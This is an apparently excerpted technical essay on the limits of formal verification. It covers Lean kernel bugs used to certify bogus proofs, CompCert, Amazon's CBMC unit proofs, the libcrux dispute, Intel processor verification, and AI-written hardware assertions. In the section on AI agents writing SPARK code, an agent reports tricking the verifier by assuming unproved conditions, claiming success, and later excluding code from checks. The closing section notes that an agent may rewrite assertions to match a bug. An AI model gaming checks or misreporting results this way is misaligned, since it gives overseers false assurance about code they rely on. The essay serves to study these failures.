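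In *Postmortem for Lean kernel soundness bug #14576*, forum user skybrian quotes chief architect de Moura's account of the July 2026 kernel bug. On 25 July, Ramana Kumar published a "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture, made with AI help. The conjecture says that starting from any positive whole number, repeatedly halving even numbers and replacing odd numbers n with 3n + 1 always leads to 1. Kumar's Lean file contained no "sorry" but exploited the kernel bug. On 28 July, Kiran Gopinathan reduced the trick to a short proof of a contradiction and reported it, and Lean's developers published a fix within an hour.

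The bug involved types that are defined inside another type, such as a tree defined as a node that holds a list of smaller trees. The Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.32.2* (2026) explains that the kernel handled some of these nested definitions incompletely. If a type had a parameter that its definition never used, part of the definition could get past the type checker. A malicious program could use this to prove a contradiction, and therefore any statement.

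Comparator did not protect against this bug. Nanoda did not have it but had a different one, and Kumar showed that a single proof could exploit both. DeMillo and Lipton are right that two checkers failed on the same proof, but the checkers failed because Kumar combined two unrelated bugs, not because their programmers had made the same mistake.

A proof that is invalid by accident will pass several kernels only if it happens to trigger a bug in every one, which is very unlikely when different people wrote them. An attacker can look for those bugs deliberately, but needs one for each kernel and may not know which kernels a reader will run. Running more kernels therefore makes an attack harder but not impossible.

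AI models are also good at finding such bugs. Six days before the fix, The Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.32.1* (2026) announced the repair of another kernel bug, which Patrick Hulin had found with GPT-5.6 Sol. That bug did not affect people who used comparator. In August, The Lean Language Reference warned that some newly fixed kernel bugs could get past comparator unless people also ran an external checker such as nanoda. People checking an AI-generated proof should therefore use an up-to-date comparator and at least one outside kernel, as those who checked the Riemann proof did.

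Bugs in code outside the kernel can mislead readers too. On 9 September 2026, Trail of Bits' *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* showed Lean 4.33.1 displaying checkmarks beside a bogus proof of the theorem. The security company used GPT-5.6 to find a fault in a Lean function that cuts up text. Sutherland compiled the Riemann proof with the same version of Lean, so the separate checks mattered. Nanoda, for example, is written in Rust and does not use Lean's text functions.

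### Why famous proofs are a poor guide

The Riemann proof got the most attention, although its main statement had the least new material to read. Volunteers with powerful computers were eager to check the proof, but Buzzard knew of no one who had carefully read part of Axiom's much longer statement.

A formal proof of a famous theorem does not always attract interest. The blog Computational Complexity (2026) remarked that the formal proof of Fermat's Last Theorem "hardly caused a stir", probably because mathematicians already believed the theorem. Proofs of famous open problems attract scrutiny with or without a certificate, as Masullo's draft did. The response to Alpöge's proof is therefore weak evidence of how carefully people check an ordinary certificate.

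A random sample of ordinary results would be more informative. If experts read 30 of OpenAI's 290 theorems with Lean code, chosen at random, and found that every formal statement matched its paper, they could be about 95% confident that fewer than one in ten of the 290 statements is mismatched. Kallel and El Louadi estimate that a 223-line statement takes an afternoon to read. At that rate, the sample would take about 30 afternoons, if each statement went to someone who knows the field.

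## Defects found in verified compilers, libraries and systems

A wrong definition in a mathematics library can go unnoticed for years because nothing crashes. People run verified software every day, so its faults surface more often, and researchers have collected them for well over a decade. Their records show where faults survived machine-checked proofs and, in a few cases, how reviewers handled the parts the proofs did not cover.

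### CompCert

CompCert is a C compiler with a correctness proof in Rocq. The usual guarantee is that compiled code behaves as its source does, but this holds only if the program never does anything that C leaves undefined, such as reading past the end of an array (Monniaux and Boulmé, 2022, *The Trusted Computing Base of the CompCert Verified Compiler*).

The proof covers only part of the route from source text to running program. Much of the code that reads the source is unverified. The verified part produces a list of assembly instructions in memory. Unverified code then expands some of them into several real instructions and prints them all as text, which an ordinary assembler and linker turn into an executable.

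Monniaux and Boulmé reviewed the bugs people had found in CompCert and two extended versions of it. None was in the verified parts, and most were in the code that expands and prints instructions.

| Where | Example | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| Reading the source | A program declares a 4-byte array t, then an array of the same size as t. The compiler used the size of an older, 3-byte t | The new array is one byte too short |
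| Printing | The compiler printed the instruction "nand" as "and" | For inputs 12 and 10, the program computes 8 instead of −9 |
| Expanding | A memory-copy routine tested wrongly whether two operands shared a register | Wrong code on four kinds of processor, with no warning |
| Specifying instructions | Some instructions overwrite registers that the specification lists as unchanged | Apparently none so far |

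The bugs in the last row did no harm because CompCert kept nothing important in those registers. But a developer could have added an ordinary optimization that used them, proved it correct, and released a compiler that generates wrong code. A reviewer of the new proof could have caught this only by questioning an old specification that had never caused trouble.

Random testing exposed the "nand" bug. The tool Csmith generates random C programs, and testers compile each one with several compilers and compare the results. In its first years, Csmith exposed hundreds of bugs in the mainstream compilers GCC and LLVM. It also exposed six in CompCert's unverified front end that produced wrong code without warning. One made −1 ≤ 0 evaluate to false in some programs. CompCert's main developer responded partly by extending the proof to more of the front end. By early 2011, testers had spent about six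 years of processor time on the version then in development and found no wrong code. Because they used the same method on verified and unverified compilers, this is good evidence that the proof removed errors and that testing didn't simply miss them.

People who work with CompCert have kept testing it. The developers of CompCert-KVX, an extended version, still run Csmith and a similar tool. AbsInt, which sells CompCert, also sells a program that compares CompCert's output with the final binary on some processors. Gernot Heiser, who led the design of the verified operating-system kernel seL4, preferred to check GCC's output instead of relying on CompCert, because he could not be certain that CompCert's proof and seL4's proofs made the same assumptions about C. Two valid proofs may rest on different assumptions, and a reviewer who checks each one separately would not notice.

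Many other projects trust their compiler. Apple's 2026 proofs for its corecrypto library had more than 50,000 steps but assumed that the compiler was correct, according to AppleInsider's *How Apple turned to math to defend against next gen attacks on encryption*.

Monniaux and Boulmé also complain that academics often worry about CompCert's axioms and about the tool that turns its Rocq code into an executable program, although neither had led to a known bug. The dull code that prints instructions, however, lacked systematic tests. So even experts who look beyond the proof steps may look in the wrong place, although their attention to the axioms may be one reason no bugs turned up there.

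### Aviation rules

Civil aviation authorities accept the standard DO-178C for airborne software, and its 2011 supplement DO-333 lets developers use formal analysis in place of some reviews and tests. Developers must still run some tests on the flight computer. A proof about source code counts as evidence about the compiled program only if the developer also shows that compilation preserved the proved property, which a proof like CompCert's could help show.

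DO-333 also requires aviation software developers to justify the assumptions behind each analysis and to check that the formal requirements match their intended meaning, though the rule doesn't show how well they do that check. The Leiden Declaration has no such recommendation for mathematics referees.

### Unit proofs at Amazon

Amazon's aws-c-common library provides basic data structures for other C programs, including some that encrypt data. Amazon's engineers check it with CBMC, a tool that searches all inputs up to a size limit for one that violates a specification. For each function, they write a short "unit proof" in ordinary C, which states what is assumed before the function runs and what must be true afterwards. In its published method, Amazon recommends that engineers guard against bad specifications by reviewing each one and by reading coverage reports, which list the lines of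 code that a check never reached.

For *Verifying Verified Code* (2021), Priya, Zhou and colleagues spent a year adapting all 169 unit proofs to a second tool, SeaHorn, and most of them to a third. They reported no new bugs in the library but several in its specifications, at least three of which had been there for two years or more.

One was in the unit proof for a function that swaps items in a priority queue. In simplified form, it contained this rule:

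if a < b − 5 **and** a ≥ b + 5, check that c > 0.

If b is 10, the rule applies only when a is both below 5 and at least 15, which is impossible, so the check never runs. CBMC therefore found no violation, and the unit proof passed. The author had meant to write "or", which would make the check run whenever a is below 5 or at least 15, and a bad value of c would then make the proof fail.

Priya and colleagues give two accounts of why nobody noticed the bug. In the main text, they blame the coverage tool for missing it. In the more detailed appendix, they say that the coverage report did show the check as unreached and that people seem to have overlooked it. The appendix is probably right, since they also write in the main text that bugs remained for years "even after code coverage failures".

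If so, this is unusually direct evidence of a lapse. The proof passed, a separate coverage report indicated that part of it had tested nothing, and nobody acted on that warning for at least two years. This doesn't show that the passing proof caused the neglect. Coverage reports also list lines that are unreachable for good reasons, and they give no overall pass or fail, so an engineer may have read the warning and dismissed it. SeaHorn made the problem harder to dismiss by testing directly whether each check could ever run.

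Repairing a specification can introduce a new gap. Another unit proof concerned a function that multiplies two 64-bit numbers and reports an overflow, meaning a result too large to store. The specification mistakenly tested whether the sum would overflow instead of the product. For 2⁶³ and 2, the product overflows but the sum does not. To save time, the unit proof tried only 0 and the largest possible value for the first number, and the mistaken test happens to work for both. Amazon's engineers replaced the test with a command built into CBMC. But CBMC also uses that command in place of the library's own multiplication code, so the repaired proof compares the command with itself.

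CBMC also used its own replacement for a function that checks whether a block of memory is all zeros. SeaHorn analysed the real function and found that it breaks a rule of C, though Priya and colleagues don't know whether this causes problems in practice. An engineer who reads only the unit proof could easily miss such a substitution.

The most consequential report concerned byte buffers, which store a pointer to some memory, the capacity of that memory and the length in use. The specification used length where it should have used capacity, so it accepted an empty buffer with a stated capacity of 16 bytes but no memory behind it. When Priya and colleagues reported this, Amazon reviewed all its CBMC proofs and fixed many other problems. People in the earlier experiments also checked more carefully after seeing a failure. Amazon's engineers could evidently find these faults once they looked,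 which suggests that few had looked properly before, although by then they also knew what kind of fault to look for.

### Where verified code meets the network

Fonseca, Zhang and colleagues (2017), in *An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems*, examined three research prototypes, IronFleet, Verdi and Chapar, which keep copies of data on several computers. They found 16 bugs:

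- 11 in the shim layer, the unverified code that connects a verified program to the network and the disk
- 3 in the verification tools, two of which could make a tool accept an incorrect program
- 2 in specifications

One shim-layer bug was in Chapar, which guarantees that nobody sees the effect of an event without being able to see its cause. It went wrong like this:

1. Client A stores "NA" under a key, then replaces it with "Request".
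2. Client B reads "Request" and stores "Reply" under a second key.
3. The network delivers A's first update again, and a server applies it again.
4. Client C reads "Reply" under the second key but finds "NA" where the request should be.

The algorithm that Chapar implements assumes a reliable network, but the shim layer sent updates by UDP, which can lose or duplicate messages. To catch the bug, a reviewer would have had to compare the verified algorithm's assumption with the unverified shim's use of UDP.

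The boundary was small, with the faulty parts typically coming to a few hundred of each system's 20,000 to 54,000 lines. That is encouraging for anyone who hopes reviewers will shift their attention there. Fonseca and colleagues built tests for those parts alone that detect 13 of the 16 bugs.

They also searched for errors in the verified protocols and found none in a study that took more than eight months. Mature unverified systems have many such errors. The study covered only three systems, but finding no errors in a deliberate search is stronger evidence than a lack of complaints from users.

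### The dispute over libcrux

Reviewers can concentrate on unverified code only if they know which code that is. *Verification Theatre* (Kobeissi, 2026) studies this problem in libcrux and hpke-rs, two cryptographic libraries from Cryspen, and describes thirteen vulnerabilities that escaped formal verification. Nine were in unverified code, and one of those caused real decryption failures in the encryption protocol of the messaging app Signal. The other four were in specifications and proofs that counted as verified.

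Cryspen had advertised libcrux as offering "the highest level of assurance", according to Symbolic Software's *On the Promises of ‘High-Assurance’ Cryptography* (2026). Symbolic Software, Kobeissi's company, sells security audits and was in an open quarrel with Cryspen, so its judgements need some caution. Its reports of errors are easier to trust, because readers can check many of them with simple arithmetic.

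Under the ML-DSA standard, anyone who verifies a digital signature must reject it if a certain part contains too large a number. For the smallest version of the scheme, the limit should be 130,994. Symbolic Software's *Even More Bugs in Cryspen's libcrux* (2026) reports that libcrux used 262,066, and that the check never rejected anything because the signature format cannot hold a number above 131,072. Cryspen fixed the bug on 4 March and credited the discoverer.

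That bug was in the top-level code that decides whether a signature is valid. Cryspen's build files listed 27 modules for formal verification, mostly low-level arithmetic and encoding, but not the top-level code for signing and checking signatures. A customer who read "formally verified" would probably have expected that code to be verified first.

Bhargavan (2026), Cryspen's chief research scientist, replied on 12 February 2026 in *The strengths and limits of formal verification*, arguing that proofs let reviewers and testers concentrate on the unverified parts, and that bugs usually appear there. HACL\*, an older library with 245,000 lines of verified source code, supports this. In nine years its developers twice found errors in the specifications, while users more often found bugs in the 1,800 lines of unverified connecting code. Bhargavan admitted introducing one of the recent libcrux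 bugs, promised clearer documentation, and said that review and testing were as essential for verified libraries as for others. A Cryspen security advisory of the same day, which GCVE (2026) reproduces, credits Kobeissi with first reporting two of the fixed bugs.

Bhargavan also wrote that nobody had yet found a bug in libcrux's verified code. Symbolic Software responded with *We Found Bugs in CE Labs’ Verified Code*, which refers to Cryspen as CE Labs and reports three errors in the specifications and proofs for ML-KEM, a standard for agreeing on secret keys.

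The clearest of the three is a rounding error. To save space, ML-KEM compresses numbers to d bits. To decompress a value y, a program multiplies it by 3329, divides by 2ᵈ and rounds to the nearest whole number. Programmers usually round by adding half the divisor before they divide and then dropping the remainder. Here they should add half of 2ᵈ, but the specification added 1664, which is half of 3329. With d = 4 the results are:

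| Value y | Specification | Correct result |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | (0 + 1664) / 16 = 104 | (0 + 8) / 16 → 0 |
| 1 | (3329 + 1664) / 16 → 312 | (3329 + 8) / 16 → 208 |

The number 1664 is right for compression, where the divisor is 3329, and the author apparently used it for both functions. (Symbolic Software overstates the damage slightly when it says the specification is wrong for every input. With d = 11 it gives the right answer for 1,408 of the 2,048 possible values, including zero.)

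The running code used the correct formula, so it did not meet the faulty specification, and no sound verifier could have accepted a proof that it did. An attempt to finish the proof would have failed and exposed the error, contrary to Symbolic Software's warning that a finished proof would only have tied the code to the wrong definition. The other two ML-KEM errors are similar. One specification left out a conversion step that the code performs, and one lemma claimed that numbers from 0 to 4095 always fit in a single bit.

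All three survived because the build system accepted the relevant proofs without checking them. The build skipped the false lemma's check by default because it was slow. Cryspen claimed full verification in its documentation, but a comment in the lemma's file contradicted this. Bhargavan had written that all the code must be verified before any change is merged, but Symbolic Software searched the project and found no automated run with the slow checks turned on.

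The lapse in these cases was therefore basic. A table in the documentation had a "yes" entry, and it seems that nobody reran the proof to confirm it. The count of four vulnerabilities in verified code can mislead, because no proof had run for at least three of them.

The fourth defect would have survived a full run. The specification for ML-DSA defined the product of x and y as x times x, so 3 times 5 would be 9. A setting hid this definition from the solver, which relied instead on a list of unproved axioms about multiplication, so a person had to read the definition to find the error. Symbolic Software says this makes every proof built on those axioms unsound. That is strictly correct, since the axioms contradict the definition. But the practical damage was probably small, because the company also says the axioms describe ordinary multiplication, which is what the processor does.

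Kobeissi also compared Cryspen's libraries with the verified parts of Amazon's cryptographic library and found the same kinds of failure in both. The projects differed in how they documented the boundary between verified and unverified code, whether they ran the proofs automatically after each change, and how clearly they told users what the proofs cover. Any team can improve these practices without a better prover.

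### A verified protocol that leaked its secret

The libcrux specifications were wrong, but the code that implemented them was right. *Who Verifies the Verifiers?* (Oechsner, Pereira and Scholl, 2025) describes a more serious case, in which the version people could run was the insecure one. It concerned a zero-knowledge protocol, which lets one party (the prover) convince another (the verifier) that a statement is true without revealing the secret that makes it true. For example, someone could prove they know a password without disclosing it.

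The developers had checked the protocol in EasyCrypt, a proof assistant for cryptography, and generated a program from it that they described as high-assurance. A secure protocol has to prevent cheating by either side, and this one failed in both directions:

- The proof of soundness was flawed, and a dishonest prover could get an honest verifier to accept a false statement.
- The formal definition of "zero knowledge" was too weak, and a verifier could recover the prover's secret.

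The developers had inherited the weak definition from earlier work, so reusing definitions can spread faults as well as save reviewers time.

Referees had accepted the work for a major security conference in 2023, but it is unknown whether any of them read the EasyCrypt files. The team that found the flaws included Pereira, one of the original developers, who knew what the model was meant to represent. Oechsner and colleagues advise reviewers, as well as users of such tools, to scrutinize models and assumptions.

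### Security software written by AI agents

People responsible for code written by AI agents may know it less well than Pereira knew that protocol. In *The Prover Is the Judge*, Philipp (2026) had AI agents write about 78,000 lines of security software in SPARK, a version of the Ada language designed for verification. The software included encryption, secure network connections and a messaging client. The verifier, GNATprove, confirmed 49,280 conditions. A human supervisor gave directions and reviewed the results but wrote none of the agents' code or proofs. Supervising the first three projects took about 16 hours.

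Several faults got past GNATprove. One was in the agent's code for FrodoKEM, another scheme for agreeing on keys, which hides a message by packing a few bits into each of 64 numbers. The smallest version packs two bits per number and the larger versions pack three or four, but the agent's code always packed two. It passed every proof, as well as the official test vectors (sample inputs with known correct outputs) for the smallest version. Only the test vectors for the larger versions exposed the fault.

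According to the paper's summary, GNATprove had proved only that the FrodoKEM code was free of run-time errors, such as reading outside an array. No specification stated what the encoder should compute, so Philipp's description of the defect as a correct proof of a wrong specification does not fit. Only some parts of the collection, such as AES encryption and the SHA hash functions, had proofs that they compute the right result, so anyone who reads "49,280 conditions proved" should check what those conditions covered.

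Another fault was in the code for SSH, a protocol for logging in to remote computers. The two sides derive their keys by hashing several values in a fixed order, and the agent swapped two of them. Every proof passed, and the opening handshake with the standard program OpenSSH appeared to work because that stage does not use the derived keys. The first encrypted message then failed. Testing two copies of the agent's code against each other would not have revealed the fault, because both would have made the same swap.

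When the agent could not prove some conditions for ML-KEM, it told GNATprove to assume them and reported success. The human supervisor noticed, and Philipp added a rule against it. The agent then began to exclude code from verification. Some code, such as the part that handles network connections, has to be excluded, so an automatic ban would not work. A person has to read each exclusion and decide whether it is legitimate.

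In this project the supervisor checked what the certificate did not cover, at least some of the time. Philipp concludes that when verified code is easy to produce, the bottleneck moves to writing specifications and comparing them with the published standards. That is a plausible account of the project, but the paper does not break down the 16 hours, so readers cannot tell how much of the saved time went into reading specifications. No one separately audited the tests that the agent wrote for its own code.

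### Searches that find nothing

Like collections of misformalizations, these records can't be used to measure how often review works, because reviewers who find nothing wrong usually don't report it. If ten people miss an error in a definition and an eleventh finds it, the bug report will look the same as if the first reader had found it.

The age of a fault also doesn't show whether people missed it because they trusted the verification. The ML-KEM rounding error lasted from August 2024 to February 2026, but nobody has published how many people read that line during that time. Some may have read it and trusted the verification table, which would be a lapse, or nobody outside Cryspen may have opened the file.

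People also find more faults where they search more. If reviewers follow Bhargavan's advice and concentrate on unverified code, they will report more bugs there even if specifications contain just as many. Kobeissi's counts of nine and four are therefore a poor guide to where the next error is. Fonseca and colleagues' study is more informative because they also deliberately searched the verified protocols.

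A few testers do publish searches that found no defects. *Cross checking post quantum KEM part 2*, by bshastry, mentions about 10 million test runs that compared libcrux's ML-KEM code with other implementations and found no disagreement. In a later set of 78 ML-KEM tests by Symbolic Software (2026), Cryspen's harshest critic, libcrux passed 54 and failed none, and the other 24 did not run.

These tests ran the code, though, so none of them would have found the rounding error, which was only in the specification. To learn how well people review specifications, projects would have to log every review, including those where the reviewer found nothing.

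## Hardware design: what formal verification replaced and what engineers added

Chip companies have a strong reason to study the bugs they miss, because they cannot simply rewrite a circuit after manufacturing it. Intel's engineers have published a list of the bugs that formal verification missed in one part of a processor. Hardware engineers have also built automatic checks for some specification faults that readers tend to overlook.

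### From the Pentium flaw to routine verification

In 1994 the mathematician Thomas Nicely noticed that his Pentium processor sometimes divided incorrectly. *Anatomy of the Pentium Bug* (Pratt, 1995) gives one of the worst cases, 4,195,835 divided by 3,145,727. The answer should be about 1.33382, but the Pentium gave about 1.33374. Intel eventually offered to replace every faulty chip, at a cost of $475 million.

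The Pentium found the digits of a quotient by looking them up in a table with 2,048 entries. *Intel's $475 million error* (2024), based on a microscope examination of the chip, reports that 16 entries were missing and that five of them could cause a wrong answer. Only about one random division in 9 billion reached one of those five. The pattern of missing entries points to a mathematical mistake in defining the table, although Intel blamed a script for dropping some entries.

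Robert Colwell, an architect of Intel's next processor, the Pentium Pro, described a textbook case of trusting a proof too much, but *Intel's $475 million error* gives good reasons to doubt his account. He said that engineers shrank the table and had a proof that the smaller version would work. The proof was wrong, he said, but the testers trusted it and did not test the change thoroughly. Colwell also said the table came from the older 486 processor, but the 486 had no such table. The Pentium's designers had left some of the table's circuitry unused, so they had little need to save space.

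Pratt argues that engineers won't write a test for a table entry if they believe nothing can reach it. Pratt also argues that checking a proof by hand can do harm, because people then see little need for a machine-checked one. That is plausible, but Pratt gives no evidence that it happened at Intel.

In the talk *Chips with Confidence*, Intel engineer O'Leary (2016) says that Intel set up a research group on formal verification in early 1995. The group verified parts of the Pentium Pro's floating-point unit, which handles arithmetic with fractions. After another bug was found in that processor in 1997, the group verified the whole unit, with a machine-checked argument that the separate proofs fitted together. Intel has used the method in production since 1999. The company had a financial motive, since a 2003 analysis estimated that another bug like the Pentium's could cost $12 billion.

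### Replacing tests in the Core i7

At first, Intel's engineers added formal verification to a full program of testing. *Replacing Testing with Formal Verification in Intel Core i7 Processor Execution Engine Validation* (Kaivola, Ghughal and colleagues, 2009) explains that this seemed a poor investment because testing had already found most of the bugs, so verification got little credit.

Verification did not save much testing either. Testers list the interesting situations they can think of and run random inputs until they have hit most of them. The random inputs also hit situations that nobody listed. If testers skip whatever a proof covers, they lose some of those accidental discoveries, and referees who stop reading proofs may lose similar discoveries.

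For the Core i7, Intel went further in the execution cluster, the part of the processor that carries out the computations for more than 2,700 microinstructions. Microinstructions are the small steps into which a processor breaks its instructions. The engineers made formal verification the main method for the cluster and dropped coverage-driven testing, the stage in which testers work through their list of situations. They kept some early simulation of the cluster and the tests of the whole chip.

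The engineers mainly used symbolic simulation, which feeds a circuit variables such as *a* and *b* instead of numbers and works out a formula for each output. A program then compares that formula with the specification, so one run can cover every possible input. Testing cannot do this, because an instruction with two 80-bit inputs has 2¹⁶⁰ possible input combinations. The verification tool usually reports only whether the circuit meets the specification, without producing a certificate that a small kernel can recheck. With or without a certificate, the specification itself could still be wrong.

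Five to eight people worked on the project at any time, for a total of about 20 person-years. That was about the size of an ordinary testing team, or slightly larger, so dropping the tests did not save labor. The engineers spent much of their effort writing specifications. The public manuals helped, but many internal operations had little documentation. The engineers also had to decide which results a specification could leave undefined, which was difficult because older programs sometimes relied on behavior that was not guaranteed in the manuals.

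Kaivola and colleagues list five bugs that verification missed, though they do not give the total number of bugs they found. Three of the five reached the first manufactured chips, and tests of the simulated whole chip caught the other two.

| Missed bug | Where it turned up | Why verification missed it |
|---|---|---|
| The cluster sent a wrong signal when storing negative infinity | Manufactured chips | The specification left the signal undefined |
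| Two threads updated a setting at once, and both ended up with the same value | Manufactured chips | Engineers had not yet verified that logic |
| Some memory operations reported the wrong kind of fault | Manufactured chips | The cluster followed its agreed protocol, but the protocol was wrong |
| A floating-point warning flag came on when it should not | Whole-chip tests | The design and the specification both lacked an intended change |
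| Reading certain constants corrupted the next comparison | Whole-chip tests | Engineers had not yet verified that logic |

Three of these bugs came from wrong specifications and two from unfinished work; none came from a false result in a completed proof. The execution cluster also had the fewest bugs in manufactured chips of any cluster in the processor. That is encouraging, though the clusters do different jobs and this one suits symbolic simulation unusually well.

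The faulty warning flag shows the limits of comparing a design with its specification. Engineers had copied both from an earlier project, and both were out of date in the same way, so they matched. Kaivola and colleagues think an automatic comparison with the separate model used in simulation would probably have caught at least two of the three specification errors. Such comparisons matter because Intel reuses so much. O'Leary reports that many of its later proofs derive from the Pentium 4 generation.

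### Assumptions about inputs

The proof for each microinstruction had roughly this form:

conditions for running it ∧ assumptions about other clusters ∧ assumptions about internal state ⇒ result = specification(inputs).

When a proof failed, the engineers refined the specification or added missing assumptions until the proof succeeded or they found a design bug. They then proved the assumptions about internal state separately, using a list of about 800 conditions. But a proof about one cluster cannot establish what the other clusters will send it.

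An assumption that is too strong can hide a bug. Suppose an adder should work for any two numbers from 0 to 255 but gives a wrong answer whenever the sum is above 255. If the proof assumes that both inputs are below 128, the sum is never more than 254 and the proof succeeds. A reviewer who reads only the specification, "the output is the sum of the inputs", will miss the problem.

Intel's engineers used software to turn every assumption about other clusters into a checker that ran during simulations of the whole chip. In the adder example, the checker would raise an alarm as soon as another part of the chip sent the number 200. Kaivola and colleagues call this "extremely useful" and report that it led to many corrections. It also took little extra work, because Intel was already running those simulations. A similar checker might have exposed the bug in the distributed system Chapar, whose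 proof assumed a reliable network.

The alarms catch only violations that occur in a simulation. A simulation of the whole Core i7 ran at two or three clock cycles a second, while the finished chip ran at 2.66 billion, so a rare violation could easily escape. Writing good assumptions about neighboring parts is also hard, and O'Leary says this effort limits how widely engineers use formal methods.

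### Passing for the wrong reason

Suppose a circuit shares a data connection among several devices, and its specification requires that every request is eventually granted. If the circuit never receives a request, it meets the specification vacuously, even if its granting logic is broken. *Robust Vacuity for Branching Temporal Logic* (Gurfinkel and Chechik, 2010) points out that assuming an environment without requests would make this property true of any circuit.

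They also quote a 1997 report from IBM's research laboratory in Haifa, according to which typically 20% of specifications passed vacuously in the first formal runs on a new hardware design. These passes "always point to a real problem" in the design, the specification or the environment. The figure summarizes several years of experience and applies only to first runs, before engineers have corrected anything, but it suggests that specialists often write specifications that pass for the wrong reason.

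Bustan, Flaisher and colleagues (2005), in *Regular Vacuity*, describe how software can detect such passes. For the request example, the check works like this:

1. The verification tool proves that whenever a request arrives, a grant eventually follows.
2. The software replaces "a grant eventually follows" with "false". The new property can hold only if no request ever arrives.
3. The tool tries to prove the new property. If it succeeds, the grant made no difference and the original pass was vacuous. If it fails, it produces an example of a run that contains a request.

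Commercial tools include a simpler version. *Verify the Verifier* (2026) describes how JasperGold, a widely used verification tool, tests whether the precondition of each assertion can ever occur. (In hardware, an assertion is a property that a circuit must satisfy.)

The simpler version misses some vacuous passes. Bustan and colleagues give the example of a circuit that should issue a grant one cycle after it acknowledges a request. Suppose it instead turns the grant on as soon as a request arrives and never turns it off. Requests and acknowledgements both occur, so the circuit passes the precondition test, and the grant is always on when the property requires it. A fuller check would show that the acknowledgement has no effect on whether the property holds. But this check can take far more computation, so Bustan and colleagues also propose weaker versions of it.

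Bustan and colleagues prefer an automatic check because it does not depend on the engineer's hidden false assumptions. An engineer who writes a rule about requests expects requests to arrive and may not think to check whether any do. Unlike the programmers who judged Python assertions, the software runs the same test on every property, even when nothing looks suspicious.

A property can pass a vacuity check and still be too weak. For example, a circuit that waits a million cycles before each grant satisfies, non-vacuously, a property that only requires the grant to come "eventually". A person has to decide whether that delay is acceptable, given what the circuit is for.

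### How much of a design the properties cover

A set of properties can all be true and relevant but leave most of a circuit unexamined. *AssertMiner* (2025), a paper on AI-written assertions, therefore measures how many of a design's branches, statements and signal changes the proven assertions cover. Engineers can also deliberately insert faults into the circuit and see whether any property fails.

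Krishnamurthy, Chitnis and Prodromakis (2026), in *Closing the Loop on LLM-Generated RTL Assertions with Quality-Aware Formal Verification*, did this for properties that a language model had written for seven designs. They made 20 small changes to a design in each round and calculated

detected faults / (all faults − invalid faults),

where an invalid fault no longer produces a meaningful circuit. If the score was below 85%, the model received the undetected faults and revised its properties. Six designs reached scores of 90% to 100%. The seventh, a memory controller, stopped at 36.8%.

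Krishnamurthy and colleagues attribute the low score to timing changes that had no visible effect within the number of cycles the proof explored. If so, better properties would not have helped. But weak properties can also lower the score, so someone has to examine the undetected faults to find the cause.

High scores can mislead too, because the language model was given the circuit's code when it wrote the properties. Suppose a counter should return to zero after 10 steps, but the designer mistakenly wrote 12. A model given that code might write the property "the counter returns to zero after 12 steps". This property would be provable and would detect any change to the number 12, so it would get a perfect score even though it describes the bug as correct behavior. Someone has to compare the property with the original requirement to find the error.

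### Security bugs without a property

Some requirements are hard to express as properties. Dessouky, Gens and colleagues (2018), in *When a Patch is Not Enough*, studied 31 security bugs in an open-source chip design. Most had been deliberately added to imitate the kinds of bugs found in real products, and the rest were already in the design. The researchers use the name HardFails for hardware bugs that verification misses but attackers can exploit through software.

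The researchers could write suitable properties for only 17 of the 31 bugs, and the formal tools detected 15. They already knew what the bugs were and where they were, so engineers without that knowledge would probably have done worse. In a separate contest, 54 teams looked for the bugs over 12 weeks by running simulations and reading the code. The following totals come from counting the results for each bug.

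| | Contest teams found it | Contest teams missed it |
|---|---|---|
| Formal tools found it | 8 | 7 |
| Formal tools missed it | 11 | 5 |

The teams found 19 bugs, 11 of which the tools had missed. One was a debugging port without password protection. The tools caught a password check that compared only 31 of the 32 bits, which every team overlooked. Neither the tools nor the teams found that the chip kept an encryption key in unprotected memory. Whether the key is safe there depends partly on the software that sets up the chip, so checking the circuit alone is not enough.

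The tools also could not handle the whole chip at once, so engineers had to choose which parts to include and treat the rest as "black boxes" with unknown contents. Dessouky and colleagues warn that a poor choice can hide a bug, and that a mistake in the expert's input makes the results "essentially void".

These results describe the tools of 2018 and shouldn't serve as a detection rate for current ones. They also come from one design with a chosen set of bugs. But better proof software alone would not have helped with the 14 bugs for which the researchers could not write a property.

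### Leaks in the undefined results

Intel later found a security problem in the execution cluster, a part of its processors that it had been formally verifying for years. The Spectre and Meltdown attacks had shown that a program could obtain secret data by exploiting how a processor works internally, even when the processor's instructions give the right results. In *Hardware Security Leak Detection by Symbolic Simulation*, Bar Kama and Kaivola (2021) looked for related risks in the cluster. They added a requirement that the result of an operation depend only on the data the operation is supposed to use.

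A complete specification fixes every bit of the result as a function of the inputs, so a correct circuit cannot add anything else. But Intel's specifications left some results undefined so that designers could simplify the circuit, and the earlier proofs did not check those results.

Suppose an 8-bit operation puts its result on a 16-bit connection. The specification covers the lower eight bits and leaves the upper eight undefined. To save power, the circuit does not update the upper half during 8-bit operations. If the previous operation handled the hexadecimal value 215A, the upper half may still hold 21. An 8-bit result of B3 then goes out as 21B3, leaking half of the earlier value. The functional proof still passes because the lower eight bits are correct.

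Symbolic simulation made such leaks easy to trace, because each variable's name records where the data came from. Bar Kama and Kaivola had software search each result for names that did not belong to the operation's inputs. Of the roughly 2,000 operations they examined, 10.6% had at least partly undefined results, and 2.2%, or about 44, failed the new check. Engineers then traced the failures to see which leaks could really occur.

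The work took about two months and uncovered several previously unknown ways for data to leak within the processor. Intel dealt with them before the final product, so users were not exposed. The engineers needed a new requirement, but they didn't have to find an error in the old proofs. They added the requirement because attackers had demonstrated a new kind of danger, not because the proofs had freed up their time. One of the Core i7 bugs had also involved an undefined result, so reviewers should check what a specification leaves out as carefully as what it requires.

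### AI-written assertions

Language models now write many hardware assertions, and a passing proof can mislead engineers about their quality. *SpecAlign* (2026) reports that JasperGold proved 46 AI-written assertions that the paper's own system had labelled as contradicting the specification. The paper attributes such cases to problems like vacuous assertions and excessive restrictions. Some labels may also be wrong. But if a label is right and the proof has none of those problems, the circuit violates its specification, so an engineer should investigate these passes instead of just discarding the assertions.

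An AI system can make this worse by revising an assertion whenever its proof fails. *From Language to Logic* (Mashnoor, Kamali and Azar, 2026) describes an agent that uses JasperGold's feedback to revise assertions for up to three rounds. This helps when the assertion is wrong, but if the circuit has a bug, a correct assertion should fail, and an agent trying to get a pass may change the assertion to match the bug.

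The system in *Verify the Verifier* follows up on failed assertions by turning each counterexample into a test of the circuit. It does nothing further with proven assertions. That makes sense for finding bugs, but it means a proven assertion that is too weak gets no further check.

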